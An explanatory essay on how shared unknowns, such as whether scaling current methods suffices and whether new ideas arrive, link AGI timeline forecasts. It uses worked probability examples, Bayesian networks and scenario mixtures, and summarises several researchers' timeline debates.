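# How shared unknowns make AI timeline forecasts depend on each other

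## What it means for two timeline forecasts to depend on a shared unknown

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone. The milestone that gets most of the attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people. Forecasters survey researchers about it, pool the guesses of volunteers on public platforms, project the growth of computing power and extrapolate test scores, and their answers lie far apart. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report a median of 2047 from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and a median of about 2033, as of early 2026, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which uses a less demanding definition. (Their review has an unusual history: language models drafted most of the text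 for RAND, a policy research organisation, and the authors checked it.)

A forecaster who expects AGI by 2032 probably also expects AI to finish long software projects some years earlier, and to carry out research without help. Each of these expectations is a timeline hypothesis, a claim that AI reaches a stated milestone by, or at, a stated date. Timeline hypotheses are seldom independent, because many depend on the same latent variable, or common factor, an unobserved fact or quantity that affects the probability of several observable outcomes.

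The most important shared unknown, the scaling factor S, is whether current methods, given more compute (computing power) and data, are enough for AGI. Sarma and colleagues describe this as "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting" and divide it into two questions: whether more compute will keep increasing capability, and whether the added capability will be the right kind for general intelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) raises the same question, including whether the current approach lacks something such as common sense, original thinking or the ability to keep learning. S is presumably already true or false, but nobody knows which.

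If two hypotheses depend on a shared unknown, S, evidence about one is also evidence about the other. A forecaster who estimates the probability of each one well, but separately, can still be badly wrong about the probability that both are true.

### Marginal, joint and conditional probability

For two hypotheses A and B, the marginal probability P(A) is the probability of A, averaged over everything else that is uncertain. The joint probability P(A, B) is the probability that both come true. If A and B have nothing to do with each other, they are independent, and P(A, B) equals P(A) × P(B). For example, two fair coins both land heads a quarter of the time. When P(A, B) is larger than the product, the two hypotheses tend to come true together.

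The conditional probability P(B | A), read as "the probability of B given A", covers only those possible futures in which A happens:

P(B | A) = P(A, B) / P(A)

Two hypotheses, A and B, are linked if learning that A has happened gives someone a reason to change their probability for B. In that case P(B | A) differs from P(B), whereas the two are equal if the hypotheses are independent.

Bayes' rule turns a conditional probability round. A forecaster may be able to judge how likely A would be if S were true. After seeing A, what the forecaster wants is the reverse, the probability that S is true:

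P(S | A) = P(A | S) × P(S) / P(A)

Two outcomes are conditionally independent given a latent variable if, for someone who knows the variable's value, learning one outcome gives no information about the other. The outcomes may still be strongly linked for someone who doesn't know the value.

### Cause, common cause and containment

Two forecasts can be linked because one event would help cause the other. If AI systems take over much of AI research, they may speed up the work that leads to AGI. Sarma and colleagues describe a feedback loop that some researchers expect, in which years of progress take months or weeks. On that view, automating research directly raises the probability of AGI, and holding back the automation would delay AGI.

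Two events can also be correlated when neither affects the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives a numerical version of an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre troupe eat at the same restaurants, and the food is tainted on one night in ten. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise, or 0.17 overall. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 3 nights in 100 (0.17 × 0.17 = 0.029). Because the food is a common cause, both are ill on more than 7 nights in 100 (0.073). Once we know whether the food was tainted, one actor's illness gives no further information about the other's. Reichenbach called this screening off, meaning that the effects are conditionally independent given the common cause. When both actors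 are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is about 0.88, so the inference back to the cause is not certain.

When two events have a common cause, seeing one helps a forecaster predict the other, but forcing one to happen does not make the other more likely. A fall in air pressure both lowers the mercury in a barometer and brings on a storm, so a falling barometer helps predict storms, but pushing the mercury down does not cause one. Similarly, if a company trains a model narrowly to pass one particular test, the model's passing it does not make S more likely.

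One forecast can lie inside another because of how the two are worded. Whenever "AGI by the end of 2030" comes true, so does "AGI by the end of 2035". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such cases to a dartboard on which one region lies within another, so a dart that hits the inner region also hits the outer one. The two hits are correlated and the throw caused both, but knowing about the throw does not make them independent. Likewise, knowing S would not remove the dependence between AGI by 2030 and AGI by 2035.

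A stricter milestone can also contain a looser one. The survey that gave 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" gave 2116 for "full automation of labor", which Sarma and colleagues treat as the more demanding target. If reaching the stricter milestone requires reaching the looser one, the stricter one can never be more likely to have happened by a given date, so its median date cannot be earlier. A forecaster can check this first. Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the 69-year gap to how the survey framed its questions, so a forecaster who treated the two medians as independent evidence about AI would be mistaking differences in wording for facts about the world.

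### An example with three hypotheses

The following example isolates the common cause. All its numbers are inventions that keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody should read them as estimates. A forecaster gives S, the claim that current methods are enough, a probability of 0.4, and holds these views about three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | If S is true | If S is false | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
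| A: by end-2028 AI reliably completes month-long software projects | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| B: by end-2028 AI produces a publishable research project unaided | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| C: AGI by end-2032 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

None of the entries is 0 or 1. Current methods could be good enough for a month of software work and still fall short of AGI, so A can be true when S is false. C can be false even if S is true, because current methods could be enough in principle but the necessary compute might not arrive until after 2032. C still has a probability of 0.1 if S is false, because a new research idea might lead to AGI in time. A fuller model would treat that possibility as a second latent variable.

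The last column follows from the others. Each marginal is an average over the two possible worlds, weighted by the probability of each:

P(A) = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.50

P(B) = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40

P(C) = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30

Someone who does not know S is right to quote 0.30 for AGI by 2032, but that is not the probability in either world. In one world AGI by 2032 is more likely than not, and in the other it is rather unlikely. Forecasters sometimes reason this way. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey about computer systems that might have experiences, participants' reasons for their answers included whether the current paradigm will soon plateau and the expectation that AGI will come either soon or not for a long time.

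How likely is it that all three hypotheses come true? Someone who had only the marginals, and took the hypotheses to be independent, would multiply them: 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.06. Given the forecaster's own views about S, this is wrong. The multiplication is legitimate only inside each world, where S has one fixed value, and the forecaster then has to average the two results:

P(A, B, C) = 0.4 × (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6) + 0.6 × (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.1344 + 0.0036 = 0.138

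That is 2.3 times the naive figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case where S is true. The chance that all three fail is also larger, at 0.4 × (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4) + 0.6 × (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.312, where independence would give 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. A shared unknown makes it more likely that all three succeed or all three fail, and mixed results less likely. The three marginal probabilities stay the same, so checking each forecast separately can't reveal the mistake of assuming independence. The error also grows as a forecaster multiplies in more steps.

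In general, for a latent variable with any number of possible values s,

P(A, B, C) = Σ P(s) P(A | s) P(B | s) P(C | s)

where the sign Σ means "add up over all values of s". Each term is the probability of one possible world times the probability that all three hypotheses come true in it. The formula rests on the assumption that A, B and C are conditionally independent given s.

### What the forecaster learns from A

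Suppose it is now the end of 2028 and A has come true. It helps to picture 1,000 equally likely futures. S is true in 400 of them, and A happens in 320 of those. S is false in the other 600, and A happens in 180. The forecaster now knows that the actual future is one of the 500 with A in it, and S is true in 320 of these, so

P(S | A) = 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.64

AGI by the end of 2032 moves with it. Nothing in the table changes. Only the weights on the two worlds do:

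P(C | A) = 0.64 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.42

If A fails instead, the same steps lower S to 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.16, and C to 0.16 × 0.6 + 0.84 × 0.1 = 0.18. So the answer to a question about software projects moves the AGI forecast from 0.30 to either 0.42 or 0.18, even though we assumed that month-long software projects do nothing to bring AGI about.

The two possible updates, weighted by their probabilities, average back to the original forecast for C: 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.30. This holds for every coherent forecast. A forecaster who expected the probability of C to be higher on average after 2028 would already have reason to raise it today. The rise and the fall are equally large here only because A had a probability of 0.5. If A had been nearly certain, its success would have raised the probability of C very little, and its failure would have lowered it a good deal.

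Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners revise the assumptions behind longer timelines when AI systems can finish multiweek software engineering projects on their own, an observation much like A. The example illustrates one possible revision, which is substantial but leaves AGI by 2032 less likely than not. No amount of evidence that bears on C only through S can move the probability of C above 0.6 or below 0.1, because those are the values for a forecaster who is certain about S.

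### Why the link disappears once S is known

Suppose someone proves in 2027 that S is true, and the probability of C becomes 0.6. If A then comes true at the end of 2028, the probability of C stays at 0.6, because A's success mattered to C only as evidence about S, which is already known. A's failure wouldn't have changed the probability either, because anyone who knows that S is true would have to attribute the failure to something that has no bearing on C.

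A little algebra makes the same point. With a two-valued S, the gap between the true joint probability of A and C and the product of their marginals is

P(A, C) − P(A)P(C) = P(S) × (1 − P(S)) × [P(A | S) − P(A | not S)] × [P(C | S) − P(C | not S)]

In the example, this product is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.06, so the joint probability is 0.21 instead of the 0.15 that independence would give. If any factor is zero, there is no link. This happens when the forecaster is certain whether S is true, or when one of the hypotheses is just as likely with S as without it. A strong link therefore requires that the forecaster be quite unsure about S and that both hypotheses be sensitive to it.

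Real milestones will be less tidy than the table. An AI that can do publishable research unaided may speed up AI research. B would then be partly a cause of C, and some of the link between them would remain even if we knew S. The milestones also partly overlap, because if AGI arrives before the end of 2028, A has come true almost by definition. And if A and C share another cause besides S, fixing only one of the two causes leaves them correlated through the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of such cases.

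Treating S as a plain yes or no can understate how strongly A and C are linked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a cause with many values may screen off its effects from one another when its exact value is fixed, but fail to do so when those values are lumped into two groups. Suppose that the worlds in which S is true divide equally into fast ones, where A has probability 0.95 and C has 0.9, and slow ones, where they have 0.65 and 0.3. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.6, so the table doesn't change. But even for someone who knows that S is true, observing A now makes a fast world more likely, which raises the probability of C from 0.60 to about 0.66. For a forecaster who doesn't know whether S is true, observing A raises the probability of C to about 0.46, compared with 0.42 in the simpler model.

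A table in which S screens off A from C is consistent with S causing both, but does not establish that it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, a factor can meet all the probability conditions for a common cause without being one, and some common causes fail to meet them.

### De Finetti's theorem

A classical theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti supports the practice of explaining linked events by an unknown they share. It concerns exchangeable events, which are events whose joint probability doesn't depend on their order. A long run of similar AI tests would qualify if the forecaster had no reason to tell one test from another. The theorem states that anyone who considers an endless sequence of yes-or-no events exchangeable must assign probabilities exactly as if the events were independent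 given some unknown success rate, with a probability distribution over that rate. Early passes then raise the probability of later ones because they are evidence about the rate. The essay *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* argues that the forecaster may reason with the unknown rate without supposing that it physically exists.

The theorem requires an endless sequence and is false for finite sequences in general, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem* notes. If exactly one of two evenly matched companies, A and B, will be first to build AGI, then "A is first" and "B is first" are exchangeable, but each rules out the other, and no shared success rate could produce that. The theorem is nearly true for a few events out of a long exchangeable sequence. Diaconis and Freedman showed in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) that for k yes-or-no events out of n, the error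 is at most 4k/n.

The events A, B and C have different marginal probabilities, so they are not exchangeable, and de Finetti's theorem does not guarantee that they depend on anything like S. The case for S has to come from what people know about how AI systems improve.

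## Finding the unknowns that several hypotheses share

A forecaster usually begins with a list of hypotheses and has to work back to the unknowns behind them. One way to do this is as follows:

1. Write down the hypotheses, each with a milestone and a date.
2. Take them two at a time and ask what single discovery would change the probability of both.
3. Name the fact that the discovery would reveal. This is a candidate for a shared factor.
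4. Describe the world in which the factor is true and the world in which it is false, and give every hypothesis a probability in each.

The discovery in step 2 has to be about something other than the hypotheses themselves. For example, someone could observe that a training run with ten times the compute brings almost no improvement. This would lower the probability both of month-long software projects by 2028 and of AGI by 2032. The underlying fact is the value of the scaling factor S. "AI progress turns out to be fast" is a less useful discovery because it would change every forecast on the list only by restating the hypotheses.

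Ten hypotheses make 45 pairs, but the same few facts link most of the pairs. A shared factor can make one hypothesis more likely and another less likely. Suppose researchers find a way of learning that is far more efficient than today's and draws little on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Then "AGI by the end of 2032" becomes more likely, and "the first AGI will be a larger version of today's language models" becomes less likely.

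### Four factors that forecasters invoke

| Factor | If true | If false | Hypotheses it links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling (S) | Today's methods reach AGI, given enough compute and data | Larger models keep improving at some tasks but stop short of AGI | Raises long software projects, unaided research and AGI by a date |
| Ideas (I) | Ideas that could by themselves open a route to AGI arrive within the forecast period | No such ideas arrive in time | Raises AGI by a date and learning from far less data; lowers "the first AGI is a larger language model" |
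| Growth of compute and investment | Both keep growing at recent rates up to the forecast date | Growth slows around 2028 to 2030 | Raises new benchmark records and AGI by a date |
| Research feedback | AI makes AI research several times faster | AI does much of the work but research speeds up only a little | Raises I and AGI by a date; shortens the gap between automated coding and AGI |

Forecasters often ask whether AGI needs new ideas. This is roughly the same as asking whether S is false, so it isn't a fifth factor. Whether the ideas arrive in time is a separate question, represented by I.

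Some impressive results don't bear on I. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* singles out software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. The author expects that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on fairly difficult tasks of this kind that would take a person years or even decades. For 90% reliability, the tasks would be more like hours or days long. A forecaster who expects this whether or not new ideas are coming should not raise I when it happens.

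Growth in compute affects almost any hypothesis with a date in it. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) notes that the world's available compute triples every year, while the number of machines that print the chips grows by only about 20% a year. The AI industry has sped up its growth by taking chips and memory away from phones, games and other computers, and Wiblin expects this to get much harder by 2030. Slower growth would delay AGI even if S is true, and it would lower I because researchers would have less compute for testing ideas.

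The AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen warns against relying on compute growth alone. Carl Shulman argues that the yearly chance of AGI is unusually high now because the industry is running through possible amounts of compute so quickly. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen replies that this argument works only if all the necessary inputs are growing. He thinks one of them, the number of people doing deep original thinking about intelligence, is growing only a little.

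Forecasters have a fairly concrete milestone for research feedback, the "automated coder". The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Whether AGI forecasts should move with it depends on how much automation speeds up research. Wiblin considers a company that replaces its entire staff with AI but lacks the compute to run all the experiments the AIs propose. Its progress might only double in speed, or it might become ten or twenty times faster. If it only doubles, an early automated coder is much weaker evidence for an early AGI.

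### Benson-Tilsen and Demski

Benson-Tilsen debated these questions with Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, in the written dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). They discuss AI more capable than AGI as defined here. Demski calls it artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that can do almost anything better than people can. Benson-Tilsen uses "AGI" for much the same thing.

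Benson-Tilsen sets out his position in steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. Hardware does not come with these ideas built in, just as a heap of steel is not a bridge. People have to find them, and they can't find many in a couple of years.
3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of the ideas.
4. A forecaster should therefore be fairly uncertain about when AGI will come, with some tilt towards earlier dates.
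5. Someone that uncertain should spread the probability over a long period.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. Benson-Tilsen says that language models do badly on truly novel tasks, need far more data than people do, and do much less with their knowledge than a person with the same knowledge could. He attributes the recent rise in capability to training on human writing, which he thinks is close to exhausted, so he sees little reason to expect the rise to continue. He also thinks the models' success shows that their tasks require less general intelligence than everyone supposed, and that people have overlooked this. He believes the missing ideas are of a kind that most people never have. AI assistants might speed up the search, but probably not by much more than a factor of two.

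Demski agrees that some ideas are missing but expects them to be easier to find. His main evidence is two changes in training method. The early GPT models learned by imitating human text, so what people could write limited what the models could do. With ChatGPT, in November 2022, OpenAI added training on human ratings of the model's answers, which raised the limit to people's ability to tell a better answer from a worse one. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Their limit is what people can test, and people can test for performance far above the human level.

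Demski also argues that laboratories have managed such a change about once every two years, so they should manage one or two more before AI assistants make researchers much more productive. On this argument, developers only have to fix the weaknesses of language models that get in the way of automating AI research, and they can try again whenever a fix fails. Demski adds that the assistants may not need much creativity. If AI could find, combine and implement the ideas that people have already published, a research programme that used to occupy a professor's students for 30 years might take a few weeks.

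Demski once thought that the models' need for so much data was a basic limit. He changed his mind because of the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained models on about as much language as a person learns from and reached the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen is unimpressed, since GPT-2 is much worse than current models. Demski answers that the budgets were small and that a larger effort might go further. The result counts against the claim that this kind of model must have vastly more data than a person to learn grammar and ordinary usage, but it provides little evidence about whether such a model could have new ideas.

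Benson-Tilsen and Demski give very different probabilities. Benson-Tilsen puts the chance that the laboratories' current kind of work leads to AGI by 2030 at less than 4%, and in the comments he gives his own figure for AGI by then as about 0.5% to 1%. His earlier essay gave 3% to 10% for the following 10 to 15 years and a median of roughly 2075. Demski starts at 50% to 60% for the end of the decade and finishes at about 30%. He says that if larger training runs were the only change between mid-2025 and mid-2030, he would put ASI by 2030 at no more than 10%.

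Without new methods, Demski's forecast falls by about two thirds, so it depends less on scaling than it may appear to. He and Benson-Tilsen both doubt that more compute alone will be enough by 2030. The latent variable that matters here is I, because they disagree about how large the missing ideas are and how quickly people find them. They also disagree about research feedback, because Demski expects uncreative AI to speed up the search a great deal. A chart of test scores rising with compute is evidence about S, so it would do little to settle their argument.

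### When a factor is too vague

Demski recalls that in 2016 he gave a 50% probability to deep learning (training large neural networks) being "the right paradigm for AGI". Benson-Tilsen objects that the phrase is too vague to support conclusions. AGI will be a computer program, so computation is in some sense the right paradigm too, but nobody can write the program just from knowing that. Even if every part of the first AGI uses deep learning, almost everything about its design could still be unknown today.

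Demski defines a paradigm as a body of concepts, standards and practical know-how, and counts it as the right one for ASI if it is adequate for producing ASI given reasonable time, talent and other resources. This rules out computation as such, but "reasonable" is still vague, and Demski adds that one could specify the amounts. His own 10% estimate is for reaching ASI by July 2030 using the methods of mid-2025 and about 570 times the compute of that year's training runs. This version of S has fixed methods, a budget and a deadline, so two people who give it different probabilities are at least disagreeing about the same thing.

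A forecaster also needs to know what would count as evidence. A factor links hypotheses only if some observable outcome is more or less likely with the factor than without it.

"Creativity" often fails this test. Demski worries that people can keep redefining it as whatever AI has not yet done. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem in geometry. Wiblin reports that the proof impressed mathematicians, but also that the model had worked methodically through the possible approaches and that all the ingredients were somewhere in the literature. Someone who had not decided beforehand what counts as creativity can call this creative or not, and so learns nothing from the result. Wiblin does name an observation that would change his view, that of a model suddenly reconceiving a whole problem partway through its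 reasoning.

Benson-Tilsen dislikes demands for concrete predictions when people use them to avoid thinking about an abstract claim. He also regards benchmarks as poor evidence of general intelligence, because their tasks tend to be short, easy to score and much alike. Even so, he names three things that language models probably won't do in the next few years:

- produce many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians
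- do insightful science on their own
- match the models of the time with 300 times less training data (he later thought 1,000 or 3,000 times might capture his meaning better)

The data prediction is the easiest to check, because it contains a number. The others need a judge.

A numerical threshold does not always make a test clear. A commenter on the dialogue, who doubted short timelines because language models were so bad at acting on their own, said he would change his mind if they could handle realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours. But these tasks were cleanly specified, and the exchange with the commenter had begun with messy ones. The models have passed his time threshold, but whether they have met his condition depends on what counts as "realistic".

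### Counting the missing ideas

Benson-Tilsen also asks why Demski seems to divide the future into only two cases, one where a little more compute is enough and one where AGI may be decades away, when AGI could need a little more algorithmic work, somewhat more, or a lot. A forecaster can account for this range by replacing the yes-or-no factor with k, the number of ideas still missing.

His earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, suggests starting from a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes how long one waits for the k-th event when events come at random with a constant average rate. If λ ideas arrive per year on average, the probability that at least k have arrived after t years is

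P(at least k ideas) = 1 − Σ e^(−λt) (λt)^j / j!

where the sum runs over j from 0 to k − 1. The table gives the results for five years. The rate of one idea every two years is Demski's count of past changes in training method. The slower rate and the values of k are inventions for the sake of illustration.

| Ideas still missing (k) | One idea every 2 years | One idea every 10 years |
|---|---|---|
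| 1 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.11 | less than 0.001 |

Someone who is unsure about k averages down a column, weighting each row by its probability, and someone who is also unsure about the rate averages across the columns too. With three ideas missing, the forecast is 46% or 1% depending on the rate. So two people could agree on how many ideas are missing and still have forecasts that differ nearly as much as Demski's and Benson-Tilsen's.

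Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point in his closing remarks. He says that someone who predicts AGI within a few years has to believe both that we are close and that the laboratories are making the relevant kind of progress. These beliefs correspond to a small k and a high rate in the table. He grants that the laboratories will discover more, but does not think we can infer much from this about when AGI will arrive.

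The model treats all ideas as equal, and it gives the date of the last idea, not of the finished system. It also leaves out the possibility that the rate rises over time because AI helps with research, as Demski expects. Two changes of method are very little data for estimating a rate. The more serious problem is that they may be the wrong things to count. If the missing ideas are much bigger than training on checkable problems, as Benson-Tilsen believes, we can learn almost nothing from the two changes about how fast the big ones come.

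### Two further positions, and the problem of near-duplicates

Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in 2025 that AGI by about 2030 is a serious possibility. His main reason is that developers can keep enlarging the basic models, training them to reason, letting them think for longer and building them into agents that carry out long tasks. He expects the money, chips, electricity and researchers this requires to keep growing until at least 2028 and then to run into limits between 2028 and 2032. Either AI becomes good enough by around 2030 to help overcome those limits, or progress slows. Todd treats the two outcomes as about equally likely, though he says his figure varies between 30% and 80% from day to day.

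Demski gives a similar account in which money runs out around 2028, and expects the yearly probability of ASI to fall after 2030. But growth in inputs brings AGI by 2030 only if the inputs are enough, so Todd's forecast also depends on S, I and research feedback. Todd thinks the best counterargument is that AI may become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay poor at long, ill-defined ones, which are harder to train for because nobody can quickly check the results.

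That is also the core of the sceptical case in 2026. Wiblin lays it out in detail, although he finds fully automated AI research plausible by 2028. On a set of well-specified professional tasks, AI graders preferred the human's answer to the best model's less than 5% of the time. But an AI that Andon Labs put in charge of a Stockholm café ran the café's bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. This is weak evidence, since it is only one café and many cafés run by people also fail. Wiblin adds that nobody has a good way to measure whether the gap between clean and messy work is closing.

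The sceptics have had a setback as well. In late 2025 many of them thought AI agents would not be useful until someone solved continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job) or made some other major advance. Within two months programmers were giving agents substantial projects. Wiblin knows of no progress on the supposed obstacles in that time, and the best explanation he has heard for the agents' improvement is more data, more compute and more reinforcement learning. Useful coding agents did not need continual learning, though AGI still may. A forecaster who had assumed that both needed the same missing advance should have forecast them separately.

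Wiblin ends with what he considers the four biggest disagreements between people who expect superintelligence in 2028 and people who expect it in 15 to 25 years:

- how wide a range of skills AI needs before it can improve itself without help
- whether current models lack some crucial capability that is hard to train
- how far training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks
- whether a shortage of compute would hold back automated research

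The second and third of these four factors overlap heavily because both are largely about S, so the four can't be treated as independent. If training on checkable tasks carries over strongly to everything else, the models may pick up the missing capability along the way, but if it hardly carries over, the capability probably stays missing.

Near-duplicates of this kind can badly distort a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives S a probability of 0.4 and enters it three times, as "scaling keeps working", "no crucial capability is missing" and "training on checkable tasks carries over". If the forecaster treats these as independent, the calculated probability of AGI is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 when AGI needs all three, and 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.784 when any one is enough. If all three are really the same claim, the correct probability is 0.4 in both cases.

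Benson-Tilsen suspects something similar among people who expect AGI soon. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he remarks that they give him a wide variety of reasons. These reasons might be independent, but they might also all rest on one belief, for example that AGI needs no further algorithmic progress. If that belief were false, they would all fail together.

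To check whether two factors are duplicates, a forecaster can imagine learning the truth about one and ask how much doubt would remain about the other. If none would remain, the forecaster should merge them. If some would remain, both can stay, but the probability of one has to depend on the value of the other. Compute growth and the compute shortage in automated research pass this check despite sounding alike, because the supply of chips could keep tripling every year while millions of automated researchers proposed far more experiments than the chips could run.

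## Choosing a structure: scenarios, networks or correlated distributions

A forecaster who has settled on a few distinct factors still has to specify how the hypotheses depend on them. Marginal probabilities don't determine this, because many patterns of dependence fit the same marginals. Listing a probability for every combination of outcomes is impractical, since ten yes-or-no hypotheses have 1,024 combinations and the full joint distribution therefore takes 1,023 probabilities (the last one follows, because they add up to 1). Three structures need far fewer numbers, but each requires an assumption.

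| Structure | Numbers for ten hypotheses | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of two scenarios | 1 weight, 20 conditional probabilities | The hypotheses are independent inside each scenario |
| Bayesian network where S and I affect every hypothesis | 2 marginal and 40 conditional probabilities | The hypotheses are independent for anyone who knows S and I |
| Gaussian copula over dates | 10 distributions and 45 correlations, or a single correlation in the simplest form | Correlations between pairs capture all the dependence |

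### Mixtures of scenarios

The earlier example with hypotheses A, B and C was a mixture of two scenarios, S true and S false. A mixture can have any number of scenarios, but they must not overlap and must cover every possibility, so that their weights add up to 1. Sarma and colleagues count scenario analysis among the main methods of AGI forecasting, but forecasters must give a scenario a weight before they can use it to calculate a probability.

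Adding the ideas factor I turns the two worlds into four. Suppose the probability of I is 0.25 whether or not S is true. As before, the numbers are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

| World | Weight | C (AGI by end-2032) in that world | Weight × C |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and I | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| S only | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.165 |
| I only | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.060 |
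| Neither | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.30, the same marginal probability as before. The probability of C is still 0.6 when S is true (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.55) and 0.1 when S is false (0.25 × 0.40), so the finer table only adds an explanation of where the 0.1 comes from.

People seem to find scenarios natural. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, describe a study in which people thought aloud about small puzzles with uncertain causes. The more common strategy was to make up one or more coherent stories that fit the evidence and compare them. Henrion and Druzdzel consider this a good approximation if the stories include the most probable ones, but warn of severe bias if a likely one is missing.

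The world where S and I are both true is easy to forget, because people tend to present scaling and new ideas as rivals. A forecaster who left it out and rescaled the other three weights would put the probability of AGI by 2032 at 0.25 instead of 0.30. If AGI then arrived by 2032, this forecaster would be sure that only one of the two factors was true, although the full table gives a one-in-four chance that both are.

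A mixture with only two worlds also understates the chance of intermediate outcomes. If ten hypotheses each have a probability of 0.8 in a fast world and 0.2 in a slow one, and the two worlds are equally likely, the chance that four to six of them come true is only 12%. Adding a middle world with a weight of 0.4, in which each hypothesis has a probability of 0.5, and reducing the other two weights to 0.3 raises that chance to 33%, while every marginal probability stays at 0.5.

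One remedy is to use many scenarios that differ by degrees. In the earlier table of missing ideas, for example, each value of k is in effect its own scenario. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), which models households that expect AI to transform the economy, does the same with an unknown number of technical breakthroughs. It also treats the chance of a breakthrough in any given month as uncertain.

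### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and arrows. An arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it directly, and the arrows never form a loop. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. Pearl (2011), in *Bayesian Networks*, gives the rule for getting from the diagram to a joint probability, which is to multiply together the probability of every variable given its parents. In the example, S has arrows to A, B and C, and I has an arrow to C only:

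P(S, I, A, B, C) = P(S) × P(I) × P(A | S) × P(B | S) × P(C | S, I)

This takes 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 10 numbers, whereas a full joint distribution over five yes-or-no variables takes 31. *Bayesian Networks without Tears* (Charniak, 1991) shows the same reduction with five variables that help Charniak guess whether his family is at home. With ten variables, his network takes 21 numbers instead of 1,023.

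The network needs fewer probabilities because it leaves out some arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption about the world. The diagram has no arrow from B to C, which implies that AI capable of unaided research does nothing to bring AGI closer. A forecaster who thinks such AI would speed up progress towards AGI should add that arrow, which raises the number of probabilities needed for C from four to eight.

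Networks also protect against inconsistent probabilities, which are easy to miss. Charniak imagines someone who gives X a probability of 0.7 if Y is true, Y a probability of 0.3 if X is true, and Y a probability of 0.5 overall. Each number looks reasonable, but by Bayes' rule X would have a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.3, or about 1.17, which is impossible. In a network, the forecaster states only the probability of each variable given its parents, and any such set of probabilities is consistent.

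The arrows also help when someone deliberately interferes. If a company trains a model narrowly to make A come true, Pearl's method is to delete the arrow from S to A and fix A as true. The probability of S then stays at 0.4 and that of C at 0.30. If A comes true without interference, the arrow remains and both probabilities rise, as in the earlier example.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses Bayesian networks for scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattacks, partly because they make the assumptions clear and are easy to extend. The drawback is the number of conditional probabilities they need, which is 2^k for a variable with k yes-or-no parents. If scaling, ideas, compute growth and research feedback all had arrows to C, the forecaster would need 16. One of these would be the probability of AGI by 2032 given strong research feedback, slow compute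 growth, no new ideas and S false, which few people have an opinion about.

Henrion and Druzdzel describe a shortcut, the noisy-OR, for causes that can each produce the effect alone. Each cause has a strength, the probability that it produces the effect when no other cause is present. The effect fails to happen only if every cause present fails. With strengths of 0.55 for S and 0.40 for I, the probability of C when both are true is 1 − 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.73, close to the 0.75 in the table. Four causes need only four strengths and a "leak", the probability that the effect happens without any of them. But the shortcut would be wrong for compute growth, because compute growth cannot produce AGI without a working method.

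### Explaining away

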